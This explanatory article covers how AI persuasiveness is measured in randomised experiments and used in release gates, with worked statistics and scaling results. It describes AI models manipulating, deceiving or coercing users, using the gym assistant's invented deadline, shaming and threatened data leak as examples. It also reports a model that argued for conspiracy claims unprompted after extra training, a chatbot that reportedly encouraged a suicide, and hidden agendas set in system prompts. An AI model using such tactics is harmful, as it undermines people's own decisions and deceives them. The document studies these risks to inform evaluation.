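# Measuring how persuasive AI models are, and using the results in release decisions

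## Persuasion, manipulation and release gates: the basic terms

Conversations with AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can change what people believe and do. To measure the change, researchers run experiments in which they randomly assign people either to talk to a model or to a control condition, such as reading a fact sheet. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. It is usually given in percentage points, or simply points, where one point is one step on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. Universities and the companies that develop the models both run such experiments, and some of the companies publish results when they release a new model.

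Suppose a developer has a finished model, and people who discussed a tax proposal with it ended up nine points more favourable to the proposal than people in the control condition. The developer could release the model as it is, add safeguards first, restrict who may use it, or withhold it. But that result could come from a model that clearly explained the proposal to people who had misunderstood it, or from one that frightened them with invented stories about the alternative. To decide, the developer needs terms that distinguish these cases and a rule, fixed in advance, that connects test results to actions.

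### Forms of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides the taxonomy that Google DeepMind's later experiments are based on. A single example can illustrate it. A gym has put a chat assistant on its website, and a visitor, Ana, is deciding whether to sign up for a year.

**Persuasion** is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does and that the person could, in theory, resist. Anything the assistant writes to bring Ana closer to signing counts, whether helpful or harmful. "Aims" refers to the conclusion the text pushes towards, even if no human chose it. Some philosophers reserve the word "persuasion" for appeals to reason, and others include threats and force. El-Sayed and colleagues use a definition between the two.

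**Rational persuasion** uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The assistant calculates that at two visits a week the annual rate costs Ana less than single tickets, and it describes the evidence that exercise lowers blood pressure. She can check both claims, and if they turn out to be wrong, she has no reason to sign.

**Manipulation**, which developers now prefer to call harmful manipulation, works by bypassing or distorting the person's reasoning. The assistant might quote an absurdly high price first so that the real one looks like a bargain. This can shift Ana's sense of what is cheap without her noticing. Or it might ask how she felt about last summer's holiday photographs, and return to the subject whenever she hesitates. Everything it says about the photographs may be true, and Ana is aware of the shame she feels, but that shame leads her to override her own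 judgement that she cannot afford the membership.

**Deception** is manipulation that creates a false belief in someone. For example, the assistant says the offer ends at midnight when the gym makes the same offer every day.

**Coercion** leaves a person no real choice, as when the assistant threatens to send Ana's employer what she has told it about her health unless she signs. The taxonomy places coercion outside persuasion because a person cannot resist it in the ordinary sense. It also excludes exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues regarded both as largely hypothetical for AI systems. The line between coercion and manipulation is not sharp, though, because their list of manipulative strategies includes threats.

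The boundary between nudging and manipulation is also unclear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nudging, which rearranges the options in front of a person, from manipulation, whereas the 2024 taxonomy lists default options and decoys among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion. Real conversations can also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session, and they concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Evaluators therefore have reason to count manipulative passages within a conversation rather than label the whole conversation.

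### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Suppose the assistant shames Ana into signing, and she then trains twice a week and is healthier at the end of the year. On the account that El-Sayed and colleagues adopt, the assistant has still harmed her, because it undermined her ability to decide for herself. They call this process harm. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person comes to believe or do. Manipulation always involves process harm, whether or not it also leads to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone may give sound reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues add that arguments in a language or jargon the listener cannot follow do not count as rational persuasion, however sound they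 are.

If Ana ends up healthier, one may doubt that she has suffered any harm regulators should address, and the European ban on manipulative AI practices does depend on significant harm in the outcome. Akbulut and colleagues give a practical reason to assess the model's behaviour, which is that developers can reliably observe it before release. The model's effects on people depend on who they are and what they use it for. Calorie counting that helps one person, for example, will injure another who is already underweight. Research ethics also rule out experiments that inflict serious harm in order to measure it.

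They therefore measure two things. *Propensity* is how often a model tries to manipulate, and is a proxy for process harm. *Efficacy* is how often people change their belief or behaviour after talking to the model, and is a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is an imperfect proxy because good arguments and manipulative tactics both contribute to it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and not manipulative efficacy.

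Some evaluators do not separate persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2026)*, a technical report on the risks of leading models, counts a significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". In its experiment on reversing attitudes, six models had success rates between 82 and 99 per cent, and the report ranks lower rates as safer. By that standard, a model that corrected false beliefs with accurate evidence would look as dangerous as one that achieved the same shift by lying.

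### How developers make and run a chat model

A chat model is built in stages, and the experiments in this field mostly change one stage at a time. In general training, or *pre-training*, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using an enormous quantity of text until the model predicts text well. Studies of *model scale* compare models by size, which is the number of weights, or by the computation used in training, which depends on both the size and the amount of text. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by showing it good answers to imitate or by rewarding answers that people prefer. It is called *persuasion post-training* if the explicit aim is to make the model more persuasive. Whoever runs the model then writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The last stage is the product,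 the app or website with its memory of earlier conversations, search tools and filters. *Personalisation* means giving the model information about the person, which can be done through the prompt or the product's memory, so that it can tailor its arguments.

Different parties often carry out these stages. Ana's gym rents its model from a large developer and has written a system prompt that instructs it to sell annual memberships. The developer tested the model before that prompt existed. If the developer has published the weights, an outsider can also post-train the model further and produce a version the developer never tested.

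### What makes a release gate

A release gate is a rule that a model must meet a certain test result before release, or the developer must first add safeguards. It has four parts: a capability that could cause harm, a test for it, a threshold on the test, and a consequence if the model crosses the threshold. For persuasion, the capability might be changing beliefs on high-stakes questions across a large population. The test might be a randomised experiment, the threshold an effect of a certain number of points, and the consequence a ban on public access until safeguards are in place. All four parts are necessary. For example, a company that publishes a persuasive effect with every model does not have a release gate if it has never decided what size of effect would matter.

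Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" for each kind of severe risk, the least that a model would have to be able to do to cause the harm. Google tests models with "early warning evaluations" and sets an *alert threshold* below the critical level, so that a model can be studied more closely before it reaches that level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, experts assess how near it is to the critical level and the company draws up a response, which usually means safeguards but may mean only a new alert threshold if the danger still looks remote. Once a model has reached the critical level, an internal body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before outsiders get access. Google includes harmful manipulation among these risks as an exploratory entry. Release gates of this general type are common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,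 a comparison of twelve companies' policies, puts capability thresholds first among the components they share.

A worrying result need not block a release entirely. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* distinguishes internal, limited, controlled, closed and open release, so a developer could respond by choosing a more restricted release. Developers do sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company did so with GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, though persuasion was not the issue. Factors outside the model can also favour release. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, on the ground that one more adds little danger.

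Usage policies and monitoring are often used alongside gates. A usage policy is a rule for people, which might forbid the gym to invent deadlines. Monitoring looks for violations once the model is in use. Both leave the model available in the meantime. A policy deters only people who care about losing their account. Monitoring detects a manipulative campaign only after it has reached its first victims, and it doesn't cover models that people run on their own machines. A gate applies before release, but it is only as good as its test. King (2026), who presents Google DeepMind's results in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the world.

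OpenAI once included persuasion in its release gate but later removed it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead address persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec is a third kind of instrument, a rule for the model. Such a rule records what the developer intends, but testing is still needed to find out whether the model complies. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, asking among other things that models help users make their own decisions. It acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

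### Three routes to harm

A test also has to match the way in which harm would come about, and there are at least three ways.

An outsider may use the model to influence other people, such as a fraudster who wants their savings or a political group that wants their votes. To test for this, evaluators remove or circumvent the model's safeguards and instruct it to persuade as hard as it can, since a determined outsider would try the same. They measure the effect on human participants, then separately test how well the safeguards hold. Google's framework treats harmful manipulation only as a risk of misuse by outsiders. Experiments built on conversations cover only part of this danger, because an outsider can paste the model's text into letters and posts, and the victim may never talk to the model.

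The company that runs a product may steer its own users, as Ana's gym does through a system prompt that she cannot read, without anyone breaking in or evading a safeguard. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI's rules forbid businesses that build on its models from presenting the AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. To test for this, evaluators would put realistic commercial or political instructions in the system prompt and check whether the model pursues the hidden goal and whether it conceals that goal. They would then compare users of that product with users of the same product without the instruction. The developer can do the first part before release, but the comparison requires the finished product and the cooperation of a company that has little interest in seeing the result. When the developer runs the product itself, it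 is examining its own conduct, which matters because much of the testing still takes place inside the developing companies, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Finally, a model may influence its users without anyone intending it to. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example of persuasion by a system not explicitly designed for it, citing press reports of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. An instruction to persuade would invalidate a test for this kind of influence, so evaluators have to leave it out and count what the model does without being asked.

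In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it further on arguments about harmless topics, after removing every deceptive argument. They then presented it with simulated users who doubted various claims, and gave it no instruction to persuade anyone. The extra training raised the share of first replies in which the model argued for conspiracy claims from 23 to 59 per cent. For claims that almost anyone would call harmful, such as one recommending kidnapping, the share rose from 0 to 4 per cent, and for controversial claims it hardly changed. Training a model to recommend products, or to be an engaging companion, might therefore also lead it to persuade users on subjects that the training didn't cover.

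This evidence covers only propensity and comes from one small model. The users were simulated, so no real person's beliefs changed. The count also includes some innocent behaviour. The untrained model "attempted persuasion" in 91 per cent of replies about harmless factual claims, where arguing with a doubter means telling them the truth. A model's first reply is also a poor guide to how it would behave over a six-week friendship with a user. Kumari reports that researchers at the developer Anthropic argued similarly in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

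## How an experiment measures a model's persuasiveness

Simulated users are enough for counting how often a model tries to persuade. Measuring whether it changes minds takes many real people, because a conversation shifts opinions by a few points, while people's starting opinions differ by dozens. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe what they believe is the largest investigation so far, with three experiments in which 19 models argued for 707 political statements. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

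### One participant's path

Gareth, an invented participant, is a British adult who answers surveys on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. He receives a fixed fee. The consent form tells him that he may talk to an AI model. He has to write a few sentences about what he would change in the world, and a language model screens out people whose answers don't make sense. He also gives his age, education and political leanings.

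Software then picks a statement for him at random, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Gareth answers three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100: how strongly he supports the policy, whether it is a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" score, so that a high number always means agreement, and then average the three. Averaging reduces the effect of a single careless click. Gareth then explains his view in his own words.

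A further random draw determines what he does next. In the first experiment, three in four participants had a persuasive conversation, one in twenty read a persuasive message of about 200 words, and one in five went into the control group. For those who had a conversation, chance also determined the model, the rhetorical strategy in its instructions, and whether it received information about the participant. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in age, politics and everything else that might affect their final opinions. If participants had chosen their own group, people who were already open to changing their minds might have chosen the conversation.

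The model's instructions are to persuade Gareth without revealing that aim and, if he already agrees, to strengthen his agreement. He must complete at least two turns and can continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most people in the control group also talk to a model, but about a harmless subject such as cats, office work or printed books. Everyone then answers the same three questions again, explains any change, rates the conversation and reads a debriefing on the study's purpose.

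A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. They then compared the persuaded group with the control group to see how much of the effect had lasted, at least among the people who replied.

### What the figure of 76,977 counts

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers, reports over 76,000 participants, and the paper itself reports 76,977. That figure is the sum of three samples (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812) and counts everyone who answered the final questions. Many people took part in more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 separate Prolific accounts.

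The 76,977 is a count of participations, by 42,357 people. Going by the sample sizes in the paper's supplement, about 66,200 of these participations involved a persuasive conversation, about 2,400 involved reading a persuasive message instead, and about 8,400 were controls. The paper analyses more than 91,000 persuasive conversations because most participants in the first experiment had a second one, on a wider set of issues, which isn't included in the 76,977.

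### The estimate and its margin of error

The researchers calculate the persuasive effect by subtracting the control group's average final opinion from the treated group's. Subtracting Gareth's first score from his second would also count changes that happen even when nobody argues with him. Writing down the reasons for a view can change it, and someone who happened to give an extreme answer the first time will tend to give a milder one the second time. The control group answers the same questions, so these changes cancel out.

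The estimate also depends on which people happened to land in which group. The standard error measures this uncertainty. It is roughly how far the estimate would typically stray from the true effect if the researchers could repeat the experiment with new participants. For two groups it is

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of opinion in the treated and control groups, a measure of how widely people's answers spread, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people. Take a standard deviation of 25 points and 1,000 people in each group. The standard error is then √(625/1,000 + 625/1,000), or about 1.1 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so a measured effect of 9 points would be compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 7 to 11.

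Most of the spread in final opinions comes from differences that existed before the conversation, since people mostly stay on the same side of the net zero debate. Because the researchers know everyone's initial opinion, they can remove much of this spread with a regression, which predicts each person's final opinion from their initial opinion and their group. If initial and final opinions have a correlation of r, the remaining standard deviation is s√(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls from 25 to 15, and the standard error falls from 1.1 to about 0.67. Without the initial question, the experiment would need almost three times as many people to be equally precise.

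Hackenburg and colleagues make this adjustment, and the invented figures are close to theirs. In their first experiment, they compared 6,686 people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o with about 5,900 controls. A remaining standard deviation of 15 would give a standard error of 0.27 for groups of that size. They report an effect of 8.4 points with a standard error of 0.26.

Comparing two models is much harder than showing that one of them persuades. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

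n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Suppose one model is 1.6 points more persuasive than another, about the gain the researchers predict from ten times as much training computation. With s at 15, detecting that takes about 1,380 people per model. Without the adjustment for initial opinion it would take about 3,830. Since d appears squared, small differences quickly become expensive. A difference of 0.4 points takes about 22,000 people per model.

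With 200 people in each group, the adjusted standard error is 1.5 points, which is small enough to establish that a nine-point effect is real but too large to show whether a new model is 1.6 points more persuasive than the last one. A developer that compared the two models this way before a release and reported "no significant difference" would have learned very little.

All the models in an experiment share a control group, which had 1,052 people in the third experiment. If those people happened to be unusually favourable to the statements, every model would look less persuasive by the same amount, but the ranking of the models would not change.

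### What the control group does

The measured effect of a conversation depends on what the control group does. If the control group does nothing, the experiment measures the effect of the whole conversation, including the effect of spending nine minutes with a friendly AI. If the control group chats with the AI about cats, it has that experience too, so the remaining difference comes from the political content. This second comparison is better for testing whether the arguments persuade people.

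For a campaign that already sends out leaflets, the right control is a written message, because the campaign wants to know what it would gain by switching to a chatbot. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 10.5 points compared with an unrelated chat but by only 3.6 points compared with a 200-word message that it had also written, so most of the effect was available without a conversation.

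If the control is a conversation with a human, the experiment tests whether the model is more persuasive than the person it might replace. The result depends heavily on who that person is and how well they know the subject, and an amateur with no time to prepare is easy to beat. The *Science* study had no human persuaders, so it did not measure whether models are more persuasive than people.

Finally, the control can be an earlier model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points compared with an unrelated chat, but was only about 3 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how much more persuasive a release would be than the models people can already use. But a developer who based release decisions only on this comparison could release several models in a row, each 3 points more persuasive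 than the last, and never see an alarming result. They would also need the comparison with an unrelated chat to notice the total increase.

### Points, percentages and odds

Researchers also report the same result in different units, which are easy to confuse. For example, an experiment might compare an older model with a newer one.

| | Control group | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
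| Average agreement, 0 to 100 | 50 | 56 | 59 |
| Share of people who support the policy | 50% | 57% | 60% |

The older model has an effect of 6 points and the newer one an effect of 9. The improvement is 3 points, but because 9 is one and a half times 6, a developer could truthfully call the newer model "50 per cent more persuasive" in a press release. The developer could make the same claim if the effects were 0.2 and 0.3 points, which hardly anyone would worry about.

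An odds ratio compares the odds of support in two groups, where the odds are the share who support the policy divided by the share who do not. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5, for the newer model and 57/43, or about 1.33, for the older one, which gives an odds ratio of 1.13. The newer model's advantage can therefore be correctly reported as 3 points, as about 43 per cent (a gain of 10 points over the control group, against 7 for the older model) or as an odds ratio of 1.13. Compared with the control group, whose odds are 1, the newer model has an odds ratio of 1.5. A reader could easily mistake that for "50 per cent more persuasive" than the older model, but it compares the newer model with the control group, and it is a ratio of odds rather than of percentage-point gains.

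Odds ratios don't convert into percentage points at a fixed rate. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises support from 50 to 60 per cent, but from 10 to only 14 per cent. A change in the average agreement score doesn't show how many people changed sides. If everyone moves from 45 to 54, the average rises by 9 points and everyone crosses the midpoint, but a move from 55 to 64 produces the same rise without anyone crossing it.

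The best-known figure from the *Science* paper is the relative increase given in its abstract, that post-training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. This matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a gain of 3 points. The same gain on top of GPT-4.5's 10.5 points would be an increase of only 29 per cent. Errors in percentages can also go unnoticed. Hackenburg and colleagues put GPT-4o's advantage over a written message at 2.94 points and describe it as 41 per cent of the message's effect of 6.1 points, but 2.94 is 48 per cent of 6.1. Readers can catch this error only because the points are reported too.

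### What can bias the estimate

More participants shrink the standard error, but they do nothing about bias, which pushes the estimate in the same direction however large the sample.

Participants may bias the results if they guess the study's aim. Gareth rates net zero, reads nine minutes of argument for it, then rates it again. He may move the slider up a little to be obliging, even if he hasn't changed his mind. A control participant who chats about cats gets no such hint, so subtracting the control group's result doesn't remove the error. The model doesn't state its aim, but this offers limited protection because the debriefing explains the study's purpose, and about 45 per cent of participations came from people who had taken part before (76,977 participations from 42,357 accounts). The bias could also run the other way if Gareth would rather look consistent than admit that a chatbot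 had changed his mind.

There is some evidence that politeness explains only a small part of the effect. The smallest model in the first experiment had the same instructions as GPT-4o, but its effect was 1.2 points, compared with 8.4 for GPT-4o. If participants obliged any chatbot that argued with them, the two effects should have been closer. This isn't conclusive, since a very weak model may write so badly that participants can't tell what it is arguing for. Comparisons between two capable models are more reliable, because both give participants a similar hint about what they are arguing for, so much of the error cancels.

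Dropout causes bias when it differs between the groups. If people whom the model irritates close the window before the final questions, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. Overall dropout after assignment was low, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent, but uneven. In the first experiment, the smallest model lost 10.6 per cent of its participants and the control group 3.1 per cent. In the second, GPT-4.5 lost 4.9 per cent and the control group 1.5 per cent. The researchers repeated their analyses on the assumption that everyone who left had kept their initial opinion. GPT-4.5's effect in the second experiment fell from 11.4 to 11.0 points, and the paper's main results held. This assumption may still overstate the effect, since an irritated person might have turned against the statement. But with so few dropouts, only very large shifts would change the result much. If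 the missing 5 per cent had each moved ten points in the wrong direction, the effect would still be a little over 10 points.

The choice of issues affects the result, and no statistical correction can fix that. People are probably easier to persuade about a planning reform they have never thought about than about abortion, so an evaluator can raise or lower the score by choosing the questions. The researchers took the first ten statements from opinion polls, selecting for moderate public support and political balance. They later added 697 more, some based on polling topics and others written by GPT-4o, after removing topics that named individual people. Among participants who also answered the follow-up, GPT-4o's effect was 8.8 points on the ten statements and 9.0 on the wider set, so the average doesn't seem to depend on the original selection. But it is an average over policy questions,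 so it is weak evidence of how far a model could change someone's opinion of a particular politician.

An experiment can understate a model's persuasiveness when participants already hold opinions near the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by at most 10 points. Suppose one model would move anybody by 10 points and another by 20, where the scale allows it, and half the participants start at 50 and half at 90. The average effects are 10 and 15 points, so the second model appears only one and a half times as persuasive as the first when it is actually twice as persuasive. Choosing statements with moderate support reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some individuals still hold strong views. Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average effect was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 points for those who had initially disagreed.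 Part of that gap is probably due to the second group starting further from the top of the scale. An evaluator who reports only one of these figures should say which, because a model with these results would be below a 12-point threshold on the first figure but above it on the second.

A last bias comes from testing many combinations and reporting the best. With 19 models and eight strategies, some combinations will score well partly by luck, and the highest score will usually exceed what the same combination would achieve in a new experiment. To estimate the effect of the most persuasive combinations, the researchers therefore used one part of the data to predict which conversations would be most persuasive and measured the effect in another part.

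## The effect of model size

Two large studies, one of short written messages and one of conversations, found that larger models tend to be more persuasive. But among the commercial models people use, size is a poor guide to which one is the most persuasive. This matters to regulators because, if size were a good guide, they could estimate a model's persuasive effect before anyone had tested it, from the amount of computation used to train it.

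### Points per tenfold increase

Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For the open models in the *Science* study, the totals given by Hackenburg and colleagues equal six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. Alibaba trained Qwen1.5-14B, which has 14 billion weights, on 4 trillion tokens, using 3.4 × 10²³ operations. Meta's Llama 3 8B has only 8 billion weights, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens and so used more than twice as much computation. Which model is larger therefore depends on whether size means weights or computation, and the two studies used different measures.

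The models in the conversation experiments range from 7.2 × 10²¹ operations to roughly 4.6 × 10²⁶, a factor of about 64,000. On an ordinary axis, most of them would sit on top of one another at the left-hand edge. A logarithmic axis gives every multiplication by ten the same width. If the persuasive effects then fall roughly along a straight line, its equation is

effect = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

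where the slope, b, is the number of points gained each time computation increases tenfold. With a slope of 1.6, ten times the computation adds 1.6 points, and doubling it adds about 0.5.

A straight line on this kind of plot already implies diminishing returns. If a model costs £1 million to train and training cost is proportional to computation, the first extra 1.6 points cost another £9 million, the next 1.6 cost £90 million, and the 1.6 after that cost £900 million.

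### Single messages

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) compared successive generations of Claude models, which can differ in training data and post-training as well as in size. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The models had between 70 million and 72 billion weights and came from five families, which are sets of models that one developer builds in several sizes, mostly from the same or similar text. The researchers started from versions that had received only general training and gave each the same post-training on 10,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They also included two commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The developers of these two have not published their sizes, so the researchers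 assumed 300 billion weights for each and checked that larger guesses gave similar results.

Each model wrote three arguments of about 200 words for each of ten US policy positions, making 720 messages in all. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on one of the positions. Most read a message first, while the control group did not. A message from a model of average size shifted opinion by 5.8 points. The effect rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights (95 per cent interval roughly 1.5 to 4.3), or 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of that number.

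Persuasiveness rose little at the top of the size range, which that average doesn't show. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion weights, was about as persuasive as the two commercial models, which are probably at least forty times its size. The slope also varied between issues. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), shows persuasiveness levelling off early for affirmative action but continuing to rise with model size for the privatisation of veterans' healthcare, so a test on a single issue could be misleading about the effect of size.

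The researchers then compared several curves. An S-shaped (log-logistic) curve, which levels off more sharply than a straight line on the logarithmic plot, fitted the data best. It predicts a gain of less than 1 point for a model with 3 trillion weights, ten times the assumed size of the commercial models, and 1.25 points for one with 30 trillion. A power law, which keeps climbing, would give as much as 5 points. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the S-shaped curve and 1.51 for the power law. Another standard measure of fit favours the S-shaped curve more clearly, but these comparisons were exploratory, and the two curves fit the existing models almost equally well while predicting very different gains for larger ones.

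The gains from size may run out because a larger model's advantage is mainly that it reliably writes the argument it was asked for. The researchers checked whether each message was legible, on the right topic and on the right side of the argument. Small models often failed these checks, while the two commercial models already had full marks. A model that averaged 2 or less out of 3 was estimated to have no persuasive effect, and once the analysis adjusted for the score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Readability, message length, and moral or emotional language did not explain the larger models' advantage.

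The explanation is plausible but unproven. Nobody randomly assigned the scores to models, and a model that stays on topic probably also does other things well that the researchers did not measure. The preprint described an "imminent ceiling" on the gains from size. The published version says only that such a ceiling may come soon, for single messages from models not trained to persuade.

### Conversations

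Holding a persuasive conversation is harder for a model than writing a 200-word message, because it has to answer objections and keep arguing for several turns. A larger model may therefore still have an advantage in conversation after smaller ones have learned to write a coherent paragraph.

The *Science* study tested this with 17 models, leaving out any version with persuasion post-training. Across all of them, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training computation, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.07 to 2.13. The message study's figure of 2.9 points is hard to compare with this, because that study measured size by number of weights and included models so small they could barely write English, where there is most to gain. For the largest models, its best-fitting curve predicts less than a point from a tenfold increase, so size may matter more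 in conversations than in messages.

Ten of the 17 were open models, seven from the Qwen family and three from Llama. The researchers gave all ten the same post-training, on 100,000 general conversations from the public UltraChat collection, none chosen for persuasiveness. Differences in how developers had turned the models into chatbots therefore could not explain the results. Among these ten, the slope was 1.83 points, with an interval of 1.42 to 2.25. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, had an effect of 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, had an effect of 8.7 points. The larger models in this group also made more accurate claims, so inaccuracy does not explain their advantage.

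Developers post-trained the other seven models themselves, using different and mostly secret methods. The slope for these models was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Size may still make a difference to such models, since the interval includes the slope for the whole set, but other differences between them are large enough to hide any effect of size.

Models of the same size can differ in how persuasive they are. The first experiment tested two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, one with the researchers' standard post-training and the other Alibaba's own chat version. Both had the same number of weights and the same general training, but the researchers' version had an effect of 6.3 points and Alibaba's had an effect of 8.7. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, closing that gap through size alone would take more than thirty times the computation. In the third experiment,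 three of the four commercial models ranked in reverse order of size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the largest effect, followed by GPT-4.5, with about five times its computation, and then xAI's Grok 3, with about twelve times. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came last. The March 2025 version was about 2 points above the fitted line, and Grok 3 was about 2 points below it.

Some of this scatter may come from errors in the computation estimates on the horizontal axis. OpenAI and xAI have not published how much computation they used to train these models, so the researchers relied on estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, and for GPT-4.5 on remarks by industry insiders that it took about ten times as much as GPT-4. However, a twofold error would move a model by only 0.5 points relative to the line, which is too little to explain the gap between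 the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and Grok 3.

### What a hundredfold increase would add

The slope is the gain per tenfold increase in computation, so a hundredfold increase should add twice the slope. The researchers estimated that leading models in 2025 had an average effect of 10.6 points. If the slope for all 17 models held, a model with a hundred times the computation would reach about 13.8 points, but this prediction depends on which models are used to estimate the slope.

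| Slope estimated from | Gain from 10 times the computation | Gain from 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 models | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.3) |
| Ten open models with the same post-training | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3) | 3.7 (2.8 to 4.5) |
| Seven models with their developers' post-training | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.9) | 0.6 (−2.4 to 3.7) |

The uncertainty grows if a developer uses the slope to predict when a model will cross a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 15 points, which is 4.4 above the 2025 average. With a slope of 1.59, a model would need about 590 times the computation to reach it. At the top of the slope's interval it would need about 120 times, and at the bottom about 13,000 times. With a range this wide, a forecast of when a model will reach a release threshold can be nearly useless, even if the slope is fairly precise.

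These ranges also assume that the line stays straight, and there are signs that it may not. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the straight line with a flexible curve and kept the line because the curve did not predict significantly better. For the ten open models with the same post-training, though, the curve predicted somewhat better, by nearly two standard errors. The individual results also suggest a bend, since the effect rose by about 3 points per tenfold increase in size between the half-billion and 7-billion Qwen models, but by about 1.4 between that 7-billion model and the largest Llama. Ten models are too few to be sure, but if the line does bend, future models will gain less from size than the table predicts.

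Hackenburg and colleagues also cite theories of communication that put a hard ceiling on how far people can be persuaded, and they doubt that investment in computing can keep growing at its past rate. But they note that a new model design could make size matter more again. The intervals don't account for any of these possibilities, because they describe only how well the tested models fit a line.

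### Newer models

Researchers have since tested newer models, but without isolating the effect of size. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements and that some were more persuasive than others. The differences between models could come from size or from post-training.

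In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and some older models are more persuasive than skilled people. Conversations with the models shifted opinion by about 13 to 14 points more than an unrelated chat did. The 2025 figure was lower, at 10.6 points, but it averages over eight rhetorical strategies, while the 2026 study used only the most effective one, which tells the model to supply facts and evidence. In the third *Science* experiment, that strategy scored about 3 points above the average of the eight. Adding that difference to 10.6 gives about 13.6, almost the same as the 2026 result.

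There is no sign of a jump between the two generations, but the comparison is rough because the issues and participants differed and the 2026 average includes GPT-4o itself. It neither confirms nor contradicts the slope. A proper test would require knowing how much computation was used to train each new model, which developers rarely disclose.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make the measure less useful. The *Science* study counted only the computation used for general training, and left out the computation used for post-training and for composing a reply. A developer can increase both of these without changing the study's measure.

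### Computation as a trigger for testing

Regulators like thresholds on training computation because a developer knows the figure before training ends and checking it needs no human participants. The European Union's AI Act uses one to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Such a threshold would exclude models that are very weak at persuasion reasonably well. In the conversation experiments, all three models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations had effects of about 3 points or less, and every model above that level had an effect of nearly 5 points or more.

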